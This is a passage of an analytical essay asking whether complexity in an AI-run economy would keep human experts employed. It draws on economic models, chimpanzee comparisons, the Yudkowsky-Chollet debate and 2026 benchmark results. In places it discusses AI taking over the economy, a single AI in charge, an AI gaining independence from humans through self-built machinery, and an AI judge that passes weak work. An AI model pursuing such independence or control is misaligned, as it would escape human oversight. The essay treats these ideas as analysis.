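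Farrell found the argument plausible but thought it rested more on modelling than on evidence. The anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd later supplied some data by counting the kinds of fishing and shellfish-gathering tools in ten island societies in Oceania at about the time of early contact with Europeans. Malekula, with about 1,100 people in their data, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Islands with more people generally had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones, although Yap had 43 kinds with fewer than 5,000 people and Manus had 28 with 13,000. Bettencourt and colleagues cite these results as a parallel to their own findings on cities. The number of kinds again grew more slowly than population, since Hawaii had 250 times as many people as Malekula but between five and six times as many kinds of tool.

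Critics have attacked both the model and the evidence. Dwight Read argued that the Tasmanians' tools may have been adequate for the way they lived, in which case there is no loss of skill to explain. Krist Vaesen and colleagues objected in 2016 that people in small societies often learn from parents and other relatives, not from the most skilled person in the population. They also cited studies of hunter-gatherers in which population size did not predict the complexity of tools, but the risk of food shortages sometimes did. Henrich, Boyd and others replied that what matters is the number of people who share ideas, which may be far larger than one band or tribe. This reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test because nobody recorded who learned from whom.

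Ten islands are also a small sample, and Hawaii differs from the others in more than population. The model seems believable as an explanation of how difficult skills can disappear, but the case that this happened in Tasmania is much weaker. Applying the model to an industrial society is harder still. One of Farrell's readers objected that the Tasmanians had no writing, whereas a modern society has recorded most of its knowledge. Even if the model is right, N counts everyone who learns a skill from the others, and in Tasmania those were ordinary people making their own tools, not professionals.

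### Which way causation runs

If large populations tend to be complex, the reason may be that complexity requires many people, or that having many people makes complexity possible. The argument depends on the first explanation. The economist Adam Smith proposed the second in 1776, when he argued that the size of the market limits the division of labour. He observed that a porter can make a full-time living in a city but not in a village, where too few people need things carried.

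Carollo and colleagues tested Smith's idea by following the same American counties over time. When a county's population grew by 1%, its number of job titles grew by about 0.5%. The relationship was nearly as strong within individual industries, so it wasn't only due to larger counties having more industries. This fits Smith's idea, but the causation could also run the other way, since new kinds of work can attract people to a county.

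They had better evidence on technology. To isolate its effect, they studied increases in patents after breakthrough inventions and, separately, after the construction of public libraries funded by the industrialist Andrew Carnegie. A 1% increase in patents led to about 0.35% more job titles in the industries and about 0.29% more in the cities. The library result is valid only if libraries affected jobs solely by encouraging invention, which is doubtful because people could also use them to train for new occupations. Still, both methods gave evidence that invention creates new kinds of work. If so, a society can become more specialised without population growth.

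A count of jobs can overstate how complex a society is. In Smith's example, a city might have a separate joiner, cabinet-maker, wheelwright and cart-maker, while in the country one carpenter did all of this work. Some of the growth in job titles may therefore reflect a finer division of the same work rather than an increase in complexity. How many trades one worker can combine depends on how much that worker can learn.

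Causation probably runs both ways. A large market makes it worthwhile to train a specialist in repairing hospital scanners, and once hospitals rely on scanners, somebody has to repair them. Only the second effect supports the premise, and nearly all of the measurements combine the two. Stross's estimate of the minimum population has the same problem. Today's technology developed in a world with billions of potential workers and customers, so far more people may maintain it now than it requires.

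The evidence supports a modest version of the premise: with a given technology, a society that carries out more functions needs more skilled work, including some extra work to coordinate them. The rise of engineers and accountants fits this, and the study of managers supports it more weakly. The evidence does not support a fixed ratio between complexity and experts. When technology changes, the number of experts can fall while the range of services grows, as happened in telecommunications. Every worker in these studies was human, so the results don't show how the human share of the work might change.

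## What the comparison with chimpanzees shows

Those studies leave out the case of humans and chimpanzees, in which one species does all the skilled work while a less able one lives alongside it. People have drawn three different conclusions from this comparison.

Supporters of the argument from complexity can argue that because a troop of chimpanzees needs no professionals and an industrial society needs millions, an AI-run world, which would be more complex still, should need even more. Their opponents point out that none of the professionals in an industrial society are chimpanzees, and conclude that rising complexity creates no demand for the less able species. Other writers claim more broadly that AI will be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, in both ability and power.

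The extrapolation does not account for who holds the jobs. A chimpanzee troop has no professionals and an industrial society has millions, but none of them are chimpanzees. If an AI-run world continued this pattern, it would have more professionals than today, and the new ones would be AI systems. The comparison therefore supports the premise that a more complex society has more expert work, but not the conclusion that humans would still be needed to do it.

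The opponents' reply relies on much less than the broader claim does, because it depends only on who does skilled work today. The broader claim is a forecast about AI, and most of the published debate is about that forecast.

### Yudkowsky's answer to Chollet

In 2017 the AI researcher François Chollet published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". In an intelligence explosion, an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one again, until machines are far more capable than people. Chollet argued that a mind's abilities depend on its body, its upbringing and the culture around it, and that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in places such as books, computers and science. He saw software as one part of the economy, and thought the other parts limit how useful it can be. If he is right, AI will contribute to human civilisation and continue to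 depend on it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered Chollet point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky repeatedly asks whether an argument against superhuman AI would also prove that humans cannot be much more capable than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings, as humans do, but only humans have built rockets and walked on the Moon.

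Yudkowsky applies the same test to Chollet's point about the economy. An imaginary sceptic calls the chimpanzee one cog in the ecology and asks how a "superchimp" could expand its economy faster than the ecology produces chimpanzee food. Humans did something like this when they began to grow their own food. Yudkowsky then imagines an AI that can design a protein to fold into any shape it needs, and so can build its own biological machinery. He sees no reason such an AI would still need most of what the human economy produces.

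This is a good test of Chollet's reasoning, because a species can start as a small part of a larger system and later stop depending on most of it. But the AI in the example is independent only because Yudkowsky gave it that ability. He says he is judging Chollet's arguments, not making the whole case for an intelligence explosion. Chollet could still be right that AI will depend on the human economy for a long time, even if his reasons don't prove it.

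Yudkowsky has firmer evidence that a single system can overtake what many people have built up together. Go players learn from masters and from records of old games, and no human could reinvent all this knowledge alone. The program AlphaGo Zero surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. In chess, the world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who worked out their moves together in an online forum. But these are board games with fixed rules, and a program can easily play itself millions of times. An AI learning to maintain a real power station would have to learn without wrecking it even once.

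### Steps that can happen only once

Vinding accepts that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees but doubts that AI can open a similar gap over humans. In his view, much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from two steps from zero to one, one of which was the move from no symbolic language to a language in which people can do physics and biology. Humans can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so later science can improve those predictions only slightly.

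The other change was the development of cumulative technology. Chimpanzees use sticks and stones, but Vinding holds that only humans improve on their ancestors' inventions. Humans once harvested no energy beyond what they digested, and now use hundreds of quintillions of joules a year. AI might use far more, but he regards that as an expansion of something that already exists.

Vinding's view that human power comes from cooperation supports the same conclusion. Chimpanzees have better working memory than humans, and humans gained most of their power through culture, long after their ancestors had separated from those of chimpanzees. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's cognitive capacity from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with the help of technology. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson,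 an economist, says that language and cultural evolution came from several modest improvements to the brain, not from a clearly different design. If this is right, a better brain alone would not give one machine the kind of lead that humans have over chimpanzees.

Vinding quotes two writers who extend the point to understanding. Hanson rejects the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. He thinks goldfish fail to understand humans mainly because they cannot think abstractly, whereas humans can, and already know a good deal about minds. Ramez Naam argues that people can reason about a Matrioshka brain, a computer built around an entire star, in ways that chimpanzees cannot reason about human society. People know that physics limits how much it could compute and that the speed of light sets a minimum delay for messages between two such brains.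 They can also infer from game theory that its parts would probably compete for its finite resources.

Hanson and Naam argue well against the claim that AI will be beyond all human comprehension. But professional work takes more than a grasp of general principles, and someone who can calculate the maximum efficiency of an engine may be unable to repair one. Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of an air conditioner to a person from 1517, who would not recognise it as a way to cool a house because nobody yet knew how a gas's temperature depends on its pressure. That person could learn, which no chimpanzee could, but anyone who needed an air conditioner would hire someone who already knew how to build one.

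### The range of ability in chess

Vinding also criticises a popular picture that scores rats at 30 for intelligence, chimpanzees at 60, the average human at 98 and Einstein at 100, with future AI hundreds of points higher. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses the term "linear model" for the assumption behind such pictures, that all intelligent beings can be ranked, at least roughly, from less to more intelligent. As Vinding reads the scale, the best human should be much closer to a human novice than to the best possible machine.

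He checks this with chess, where players and programs share a common measure, the Elo rating. If one player is rated D points below another, the weaker player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400))

Vinding gives these ratings, as of 2020:

| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Early beginner | about 300 |
| Novice | about 800 |
| Expert | 2000–2199 |
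| Magnus Carlsen, highest human rating | 2882 |
| Best possible machine (estimate) | about 3600 |

Carlsen's chess rating is nearly 2,600 points above a beginner's but only about 720 below the estimated limit. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating Kasparov in 1997, and by then they had about a million times more computing power.

The human range in chess is clearly wide, but Vinding acknowledges that one game is a limited test. The short distance to the top may also be particular to chess. A player who makes almost no mistakes has little left to improve, while someone designing engines or medicines may have much more room to improve.

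Human experts can become unnecessary in a field even if the gap between them and AI is small compared with the range of human ability, and much smaller than the gap between humans and chimpanzees. In chess, the formula implies that Carlsen at his best would score about 1.6% against the best possible machine, so his advice would be of little use. The evidence that mixed teams of humans and AI now play worse than AI alone suggests the same.

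### Copying, speed and pooled knowledge

The opening post of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, questions whether one pair of species can support general lessons. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than the leopards they live alongside, yet they don't dominate them, and leopards sometimes kill them. If greater intelligence were enough to take control, we would expect more intelligent animals to dominate less intelligent ones in other cases too. The post suggests that humans crossed some threshold that other animals did not, and that there is no strong reason to be confident that AI will cross another.

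Other participants suggest what that threshold might be. Training a human expert from scratch takes 20 to 30 years, but an AI could copy itself in seconds or minutes. One system could also have expert knowledge of every field, so it could apply a discovery in one field to another without waiting decades for people to notice it. And it would not lose its expertise through ageing and death. To show the effect of speed, one participant imagines waking up for one day each month while everyone else carries on as usual. The others would be living only about thirty times as fast, but after a few days awake, the changes would probably be overwhelming.

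One participant replies, much as Vinding would, that a species either accumulates culture or doesn't, and that since humans already do, AI could only do it faster. This reply is strongest if chimpanzees have no cumulative culture at all, which is less certain than Vinding suggests. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues found that chimpanzees can learn from others a skill they failed to invent themselves (*Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, 2024). That ability may be necessary for cumulative culture, but it falls short of improving a skill over generations.

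*Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees* cites evidence that humans and other primates differ mainly in how they copy one another and in how often and how quickly they invent and spread new behaviour. If such differences were enough to separate human society from chimpanzee society, a further increase in speed and scale might also matter a great deal. The paper notes that researchers still disagree about when the capacity for cumulative culture first appeared among primates.

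Even if the step to cumulative culture can happen only once, AI does not have to repeat it. Current models learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they start with much of what people took thousands of years to work out. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion doubts that a language model trained in 1950 could have done much, because it would have had no internet to learn from.

This also weakens any case for human experts based on Vinding's point about collective power. He may well be right that a single clever machine would achieve little alone, but thousands of copies of an AI could cooperate and share what they learned, which would make them a collective too. Much of their knowledge would come from humans, but they would not have to employ human experts as a result.

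### One counterexample

The reply that human society employs no chimpanzee professionals does not depend on who is right in this debate. If complexity alone created a need for professionals from a given group, it would do so for any group. The complexity of human society has created no need for chimpanzee professionals, so anyone who expects the complexity of an AI-run world to create a need for human professionals has to identify a relevant difference between humans and chimpanzees.

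Humans can do skilled work and chimpanzees cannot, so a supporter of the argument could say that complexity creates demand only for those who are able to do the work. The chimpanzee example does not refute this narrower claim, but being able to do a job does not guarantee being needed for it. Engines replaced the horses that hauled goods in industrial cities because they were cheaper, even though the horses were as strong as before and society was becoming more complex. Humans are much better than horses at learning new jobs, which may delay a similar outcome. It would prevent one only if there were always new jobs that AI could not do as well or as cheaply.

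In 1964 the research organisation RAND asked 82 experts about the future, and one predicted that humans would breed superintelligent apes and cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) for "low-grade labor", according to Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*. A 1967 magazine article, reprinted by Gizmodo, built on this forecast and imagined apes cleaning houses, tending gardens and driving the family car in the twenty-first century. None of this has happened. But Bauman notes that several militaries were already training marine mammals to detect mines in 1964. A less intelligent species can be useful to humans if it has a particular ability they want, however simple or complex human society is.

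Humans have several such advantages over chimpanzees. They can follow detailed instructions, including instructions for a task that nobody has done before. They also built the present industrial system and still hold much of the know-how needed to run it. Its controls and tools are designed for human hands. Human industry never depended on machines that chimpanzees had built or on knowledge that only chimpanzees had. An AI that took over the economy today would at first depend on human experts, and the chimpanzee example does not show how long that would last.

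These advantages could shrink, however, even as society became more complex. Engineers could redesign a factory for robots, or write down what they know.

### Trading with ants

Some people hope that a powerful AI would trade with humans, and a common reply is that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of AI Impacts, thinks this reply is wrong about why humans don't trade with ants. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, keeping other insects away from crops and looking for leaks inside walls. They could also agree to leave a house, which would save its owners the trouble of killing them.

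She estimates what it would cost to hire ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants would need 2 kilograms, costing roughly $3 if they accepted sugar. Paying them $5 might be enough to draw them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small carcass, and she guesses that a small cafeteria drops about 50 grams of crumbs. So ants could clean the floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner in the United States costs about $35 an hour.

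The estimate is rough. A colony that eats 2 kilograms a day should be able to move far more than 70 grams, so the two figures probably describe colonies of very different sizes. But Grace's main point doesn't depend on these figures. She argues that people don't hire ants because they can't tell the ants what they want or promise them payment. Ants may also lack the memory to keep an agreement for even five minutes. AI can communicate with humans, so this obstacle wouldn't stop it from trading with them.

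Chimpanzees show that trade can fail even after both sides have learned to communicate an offer. *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours* notes that several species of monkeys and great apes can exchange tokens for particular foods, but a token is worthless to the animal that gives it up. In *Chimpanzee Autarky*, Brosnan, Grady and colleagues (2008) tested whether chimpanzees would give up food to get better food. They trained ten chimpanzees at a research centre in Texas to exchange food with a human, gave them pieces of carrot, cucumber or apple, and offered a grape for each piece.

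| Food the chimpanzee had | Chose a grape over it in a preference test | Traded it for a grape |
|---|---|---|
| Carrot | 90% | 93% |
| Cucumber | 83% | 52% |
| Apple | 79% | 2% |

The chimpanzees traded readily when the grape was a large improvement but often kept their food when the improvement was smaller. Four chimpanzees at another centre, most of them with years of language training, behaved similarly. They always chose chocolate sweets over sweet potato, yet they traded only 63% of their sweet potato for the sweets.

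Brosnan and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. First, a chimpanzee that hands over food risks losing it if its partner takes both items, so a small gain may not be worth the risk. The human experimenters never cheated, but chimpanzees may still be cautious. Second, chimpanzees don't take what another animal is holding, but they seem to have no rules about who owns food that somebody has put down, so they cannot safely store goods for later trade.

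Both explanations support Grace's view that a species can miss out on trade for reasons other than being useless. Humans already have property, contracts and reputations, so they would be much easier for an AI to deal with than chimpanzees are for humans. The AI would still have to trust them, and a few people willing to sabotage its equipment could make hiring humans less attractive.

Trade would not necessarily keep human experts in work either. Most of the jobs that Grace suggests for ants depend on their being small and numerous, and the simplest job is to leave. An AI might likewise pay people to move away from a building site, which takes no training. She also acknowledges that ants can do many things that humans can't, whereas AI may eventually be able to do everything that humans can. She expects people to remain useful for some niche tasks for a while before that happens. Whether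 hiring them would still be worthwhile afterwards would depend on comparative advantage (who gives up least by doing a task), not on the complexity of society.

The chimpanzee comparison therefore refutes the claim that an AI-run world must need human professionals simply because it is complex. Such a world might still need human experts for what they know or can do, and the comparison doesn't show how long that need would last.

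## Why skilled work is divided among many people, and what copying changes

Unlike chimpanzees, people can learn almost any skilled work, yet nobody learns more than a small part of it. One person, however clever, could not run a hospital, a power grid and a chip factory. People have limited hours, learn slowly, work for a few decades and cannot copy what they know directly into another person's brain. AI systems have only some of these limits, so the reasons today's society has so many human experts may not apply in an AI-run world.

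### How much one person can learn

Suppose every profession takes five years to learn, and a person has a total of 45 years to train and work. Someone who learns one profession can practise it for 40 years. Someone who learns three has 30 years left to practise them all, and needs four times as much training for each year of work as someone who learns only one. Learning nine would take all 45 years and leave no time to work.

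A person with two professions can also practise only one at a time. A surgeon who is also an electrical engineer does no engineering while operating. Ten years of training produce 80 years of work if two people each learn one profession, but only 35 if one person learns both.

The economist Benjamin Jones argued in 2009 that this problem grows as knowledge accumulates, and called it the burden of knowledge. Inventors have to learn what earlier generations discovered before they can add to it. When there is more to learn, they can study for longer or master a smaller part of the subject and rely on more colleagues to cover the rest. Jones found signs of this in American patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Over that period, inventors increasingly got their first patents at older ages, switched fields less often and worked in larger teams.

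Other causes may have contributed, such as employers asking for longer degrees. Jones studied inventors, but the mechanism should also apply to the people who keep existing systems running. A doctor today, for example, has far more treatments to know about than a doctor in 1900 did. This mechanism is probably the best explanation of why more complex societies have needed more human experts, and it depends on each expert having to learn the subject from the beginning.

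Specialisation has costs as well. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy, also economists, argued in 1992 that the main limit on it is usually the cost of coordinating specialists, not the size of the market, as Adam Smith had thought. A large city has many paediatricians who do much the same work, so a shortage of patients can't be what stops them from specialising further. In simplified form, Becker and Murphy write output per worker as

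y = B(H, n) − C(n)

Here n is the number of specialists who divide a job among themselves, and H is the general knowledge available to them. The benefit B rises with n because each person can master a smaller part of the job. The cost C also rises with n because more people have to keep one another informed and rely on one another to do their share. At the best n, another specialist would add as much to the cost as to the benefit. More general knowledge makes specialising more worthwhile, so a job can be divided among more specialists even if the market doesn't grow.

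AI could change both terms. If AI systems can exchange information more easily than people, C falls, which favours a finer division of labour. But if every AI system already has all the skills, giving each one a narrow job gains much less, so B rises more slowly with n. The formula doesn't determine which effect is larger or require the specialists to be human.

### Passing hard problems to someone who knows more

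People also save expertise for the cases that need it. Luis Garicano modelled this in 2000, and Ide and Talamàs use a later version of his model in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). In the model, workers try to solve the problems that come up in production. When they get stuck, they ask a "solver", who knows more and spends the whole day answering such requests. Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, described his job similarly in 1924, saying that routine details never reached him and that he worked on the exceptions.

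In the model, a person's knowledge z is the fraction of problems that person can solve alone. Each request for help takes up a fraction h of the solver's time, whether or not the solver knows the answer. One solver can therefore support

n = 1 ÷ (h × (1 − z))

workers. Suppose each worker can solve 80% of problems, and a request takes up a tenth of the time the solver has for one round of work. One solver can then support 50 workers. If the solver knows the answer to 95% of all problems, the team solves 47.5 out of 50. If all 51 people worked alone, they would solve about 41 out of 51.

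The number of solvers needed depends on both how much work there is and how much the workers know. If the workers could handle 90% of problems themselves, one solver could support 100 workers. An economy can therefore do more skilled work without more solvers, which fits the loose relationship between complexity and the number of experts in the telecommunications industry.

### Adding AI to the hierarchy

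Ide and Talamàs add AI agents that all have the same knowledge and can each replace a human with the same amount of knowledge. A human expert can apply their knowledge only during their own working hours, but firms can run the same AI on all the computing power available. Ide and Talamàs assume there is enough computing power for AI agents to outnumber the people who could work with them. They also assume there are more problems worth solving than humans and AI can get to, so nobody is unemployed.

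The effect on people depends on how much the AI knows. If it knows about as much as today's workers, it takes over routine work, and the best human solvers switch to helping AI agents. The least knowledgeable people lose, because they now compete with AI and get help from less capable solvers. If the AI knows as much as today's solvers, the least knowledgeable people gain, because they can get good advice cheaply, and some weaker solvers go back to routine work. The most knowledgeable people gain in both cases, because each can direct many AI agents.

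It is worth working out how much they gain, because the result is fragile. Some AI agents work alone and firms make no profit in the model, so renting an agent costs exactly what it produces by itself. If the AI's knowledge is a, a human expert with knowledge s who helps AI agents earns

(s − a) ÷ (h × (1 − a))

With h at 0.1 and an AI that solves 90% of problems, an expert who can solve 95% supports 100 agents and earns 5, where 1 is the value of one solved problem. Working alone, the expert would earn 0.95. But if the AI improves to 96%, the expert can no longer help it and earns nothing from advising it. The expert's best remaining job is to work on problems and ask the AI for help, which pays about 0.96.

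So the person still has a job and earns slightly more than by working alone, but the AI is now the expert. The model cannot show whether this would happen to everyone, because Ide and Talamàs assume that human knowledge extends to 1 and the AI's knowledge stays below 1, so some people always know more than the AI. That assumption is reasonable for the present, but supporters of the argument from complexity would have to prove that it holds in an AI-run world.

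Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice, either because of technical limits or because the law forbids it to work alone. This kind of AI helps the least knowledgeable people most, since it doesn't compete with them for routine work, but the economy produces less than it would if AI could work alone.

An AI may be better than people at one part of a job and worse at another. *The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2024) therefore divides each problem into two parts, such as diagnosing a patient and talking to the patient, and counts it as solved only if both parts are handled. Suppose a doctor can handle 50% of diagnoses and 90% of conversations, an AI can handle 90% of diagnoses and 50% of conversations, and difficulty in one part is unrelated to difficulty in the other. Each alone would succeed with 45% of patients, but if each did the part it was better at, together they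 would succeed with 81%.

In this invented example, the doctor adds 36 percentage points to the AI's success rate. If the AI learns to handle 80% of conversations, it succeeds with 72% of patients alone and still 81% with the doctor, who now adds 9 points. Once the AI passes 90%, the doctor's knowledge adds nothing. This is why Ide and Talamàs find that total labour income falls while AI catches up with people where they are better. Income rises again as AI improves beyond them, because people can then use it to solve problems they couldn't solve themselves. By then, though, they earn mainly from their time rather than their expertise.

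### What copying costs

With human experts, society pays for training again for every person. With AI, it pays once for each model and can then run as many instances as it has computers for. The yearly cost of n experts is

humans: n × (t + w)

AI: F + n × r

Here t is the cost of training one person, spread over a career, and w is a year's pay. F is the cost of training the AI, spread over the years before a better one replaces it, and r is the cost of running enough AI to do one expert's work for a year. Copying becomes cheaper once n is larger than

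F ÷ (t + w − r)

If r is as large as t and w together, copying never becomes cheaper.

Suppose it costs $300,000 to train a person for a 30-year career, or $10,000 a year, and the pay is $100,000. Training the AI costs $1 billion and has to be repeated every two years, so F is $500 million. Running it costs $60,000 for each expert it replaces. All these numbers are invented, but they show how the comparison works:

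| Experts needed | Humans, cost per year | AI, cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $55 million | $530 million |
| 10,000 | $1.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $110 billion | $60.5 billion |

The two options cost the same at 10,000 experts. A niche of 500 specialists, like the one in Stross's example, is far too small to justify the cost of its own AI. But 20 such niches have 10,000 specialists in total, and if one AI can learn all 20 fields, it can replace them at no extra cost. A general AI therefore makes it worthwhile to automate specialities that are too small to justify a separate system. A society with more functions is likely to have more of these small specialities, so complexity may even strengthen the case for copying.

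When many experts are needed, the cost of training hardly matters. At a million experts, training makes up less than 1% of the cost of AI, so whether AI is cheaper depends almost entirely on whether running it costs less than paying people. If r were $105,000 instead of $60,000, copying would not save money until 100,000 experts were needed.

In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million tokens (words or parts of words) of input and $40 per million tokens of output. FrontierCode 2.0 tests whether a change to a program is good enough for a real project to accept. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Fable's average task on this test cost $6.72 at the high effort setting and $44.70 at the maximum setting, where it scored lower than at the setting just below. Opus 5.5, which is half the price per token,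 cost $12.82 per task at its own maximum setting and scored nearly the same as Fable did at high effort.

These are small sums next to a programmer's pay, but r has to include failures and the cost of finding them. If half of the $6.72 attempts were good enough, and checking each one took $50 of somebody's time, every usable change would cost about $113, nearly nine-tenths of it for checking.

### Whether AI systems would specialise

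A complex economy would need a great many AI instances even if they all had the same skills. An instance planning repairs to a power grid isn't reading X-rays at the same time, and each one needs to know the details of its own job. This is a good objection to the idea that a single machine could run everything, but it doesn't show that human experts would be needed, because the extra workers would also be AI copies.

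It is less clear whether the copies would have different skills. On LessWrong, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel argued that specialisation and trade matter most when many individuals have different skills and limited ways of passing them on. People are in this position because they exchange information fairly slowly and cannot copy their brains. AI systems can copy, share and merge their weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Gietelink Oldenziel therefore tentatively expects little specialisation among them and strong centralisation, perhaps with a single AI in charge. The post was directed at writers, including Matthew Barnett, who expect humans and AI to flourish together through trade.

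Barnett answered that this was a poor summary. In the future Barnett considers most likely, humans peacefully become economically obsolete and either live in comfortable retirement or join the AIs by uploading their minds. Trade continues, but people take part mainly through their property and government support, much as pensioners do now, instead of selling their work. When Gietelink Oldenziel asked how many different AI individuals there would be, Barnett said it depends on how one counts. Most AIs will have no bodies and will share information easily, so counting them may be like deciding whether to count ants or colonies.

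Barnett never disputed the prediction about specialisation, and neither he nor Gietelink Oldenziel expects human experts to remain necessary. But Gietelink Oldenziel treats both copying and fast communication as working against specialisation. On Becker and Murphy's account, easier communication should encourage specialisation, because it helps specialists combine their work. Of the two, only copying removes the main reason for specialisation, which is that skills take so long to learn.

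Using the most capable AI to sort invoices would also waste money, and companies already avoid this. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic recommends its smallest current model for simple, high-volume work, Opus 5.5 for most tasks and Fable 5.2 for the hardest technical projects. Franzen adds that a cheaper model can consult Fable when it gets stuck.

This is Garicano's hierarchy with AI at both levels. Ide and Talamàs rule it out by assuming that all AI agents have the same knowledge, so passing a problem from one agent to another would not help. Once AI systems differ, a firm can send routine work and hard problems to different models, and its hierarchy can have many levels without any human solvers.

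Ide and Talamàs cite evidence from the early years of large language models that specialised AI does not beat general AI within its own field. ChatGPT did better on various financial tasks than BloombergGPT, a model trained specifically on financial data, and GPT-4 outperformed specialist models on medical tests. In a survey of about 100 large companies, 94% were using existing general models, and only 6% were building their own.

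Which general model is best still depends on the field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 167. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They found a similar pattern in the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which came first overall but did poorly in software engineering.

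An AI-run world might use several general models or hundreds of specialised ones. The specialised models would cost more to train, and people might keep the smallest specialities for longer because replacing so few experts would not save enough to cover the cost. Apart from that delay, using more specialised models would not mean more human experts.

### Shared mistakes and scarce computers

A stronger objection is that copies of one AI may all make the same mistake. Suppose three inspectors each miss one fault in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one fault in a thousand. Three identical copies examining the same evidence might all miss the same one in ten, in which case the second and third inspections would add nothing.

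A related problem arose with the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on real freelance projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the index normally relies on human judges, but its developers also built an AI judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for older models matched the human one. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of the projects by GPT-5.5 and 18.8% of those by Opus 4.8, two newer models, while human judges accepted 6.3% and 8.3%.

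The developers think the AI judge fails because it has the same weaknesses as the AI workers. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to redesign a bathroom. It submitted an attractive picture it had made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude. To notice this, a judge has to open the model in the right program and inspect it, and AI systems are still poor at operating such programs.

But AI systems don't share every mistake. In the same project, the developers had a second AI agent criticise the first one's work as a demanding client would, and the results improved. Firms can also use models from different companies, although these may have learned from much of the same material. Human experts share mistakes too, because they read the same textbooks. It can take decades to change what a profession believes, whereas a company can correct a fault in every copy of an AI at once.

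Shared mistakes are therefore a good reason to keep some variety among AI systems, and perhaps some people to check them, but not a reason to conclude that each new function of a society needs its own human experts.

Limited computing power could also keep people in work. If chips or electricity are scarce, r rises, and above $110,000 in the invented example, hiring people would be cheaper however many experts were needed. Complexity could add to the shortage, since a society with more functions to perform would need more computers. But employers would then hire human experts because they are cheaper, not because they are technically needed. The shortage might also end, since factories can increase the supply of chips faster than universities can train more experts.

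Scarce computing power may not even be good for workers. In the two-part model, people keep all the extra value from combining human and machine knowledge when AI agents are plentiful. When agents are scarce, Ide and Talamàs find that people must share this value with the machines' owners, and total labour income can drop suddenly.

### How much expert desk work AI can do

This matters only if AI can do the work of experts, and by late 2026 a single model could do some of it in many fields. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes work that one underlying model, sold under both names, did before its release. The model helped engineers with software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last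 Theorem into a form that a computer can check. No human expert works at that level in all of these fields.

The Remote Labor Index measures more ordinary work. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, it consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, in 23 fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours, and the projects were worth more than $144,000 in total, or about $600 each. The main result is the share of projects on which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

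| Date | Best result |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Mid-2026 (Fable 5) | 15.8% |
| November 2026 (Fable 5.2) | 41.3% |

The last figure comes from Anthropic, whose comparison puts both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21%. Mowshowitz sees the gain as proof that Fable 5.2 can do tasks no AI could do before. Some of the earlier increase came from better conditions rather than better models. By mid-2026 each AI had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and the AI critic. The spending limit per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, well below the projects' average price.

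In these results, projects that took people longer were no harder for AI. According to the Center for AI Safety, current models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming tasks that would take a person hours, yet they fail at some tasks that skilled people do quickly, such as transcribing music. The amount of training a job requires may be an equally poor guide to whether humans will keep doing it.

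At 41.3%, AI still falls short of the professional on more than half of the projects, and an employer also needs to know which ones. In mid-2026 the company Mercor tested models eight times on each of a set of accounting tasks. Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* reports that the best model by one measure completely solved 21.5% of the tasks in at least one attempt. But no model solved more than 2.6% of them in all eight attempts, and on 58% of the tasks, no model fully succeeded in any attempt. An accountant has to get the books right consistently to keep the job. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures are better evidence of the gap between occasional success and reliability than of what AI can do now.

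Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested six models in October 2026 on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The graders used the standards that Epoch applies to its employees. The best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) explains that this still counts as failure because a manager would have rejected all of this work or sent it back for revision.

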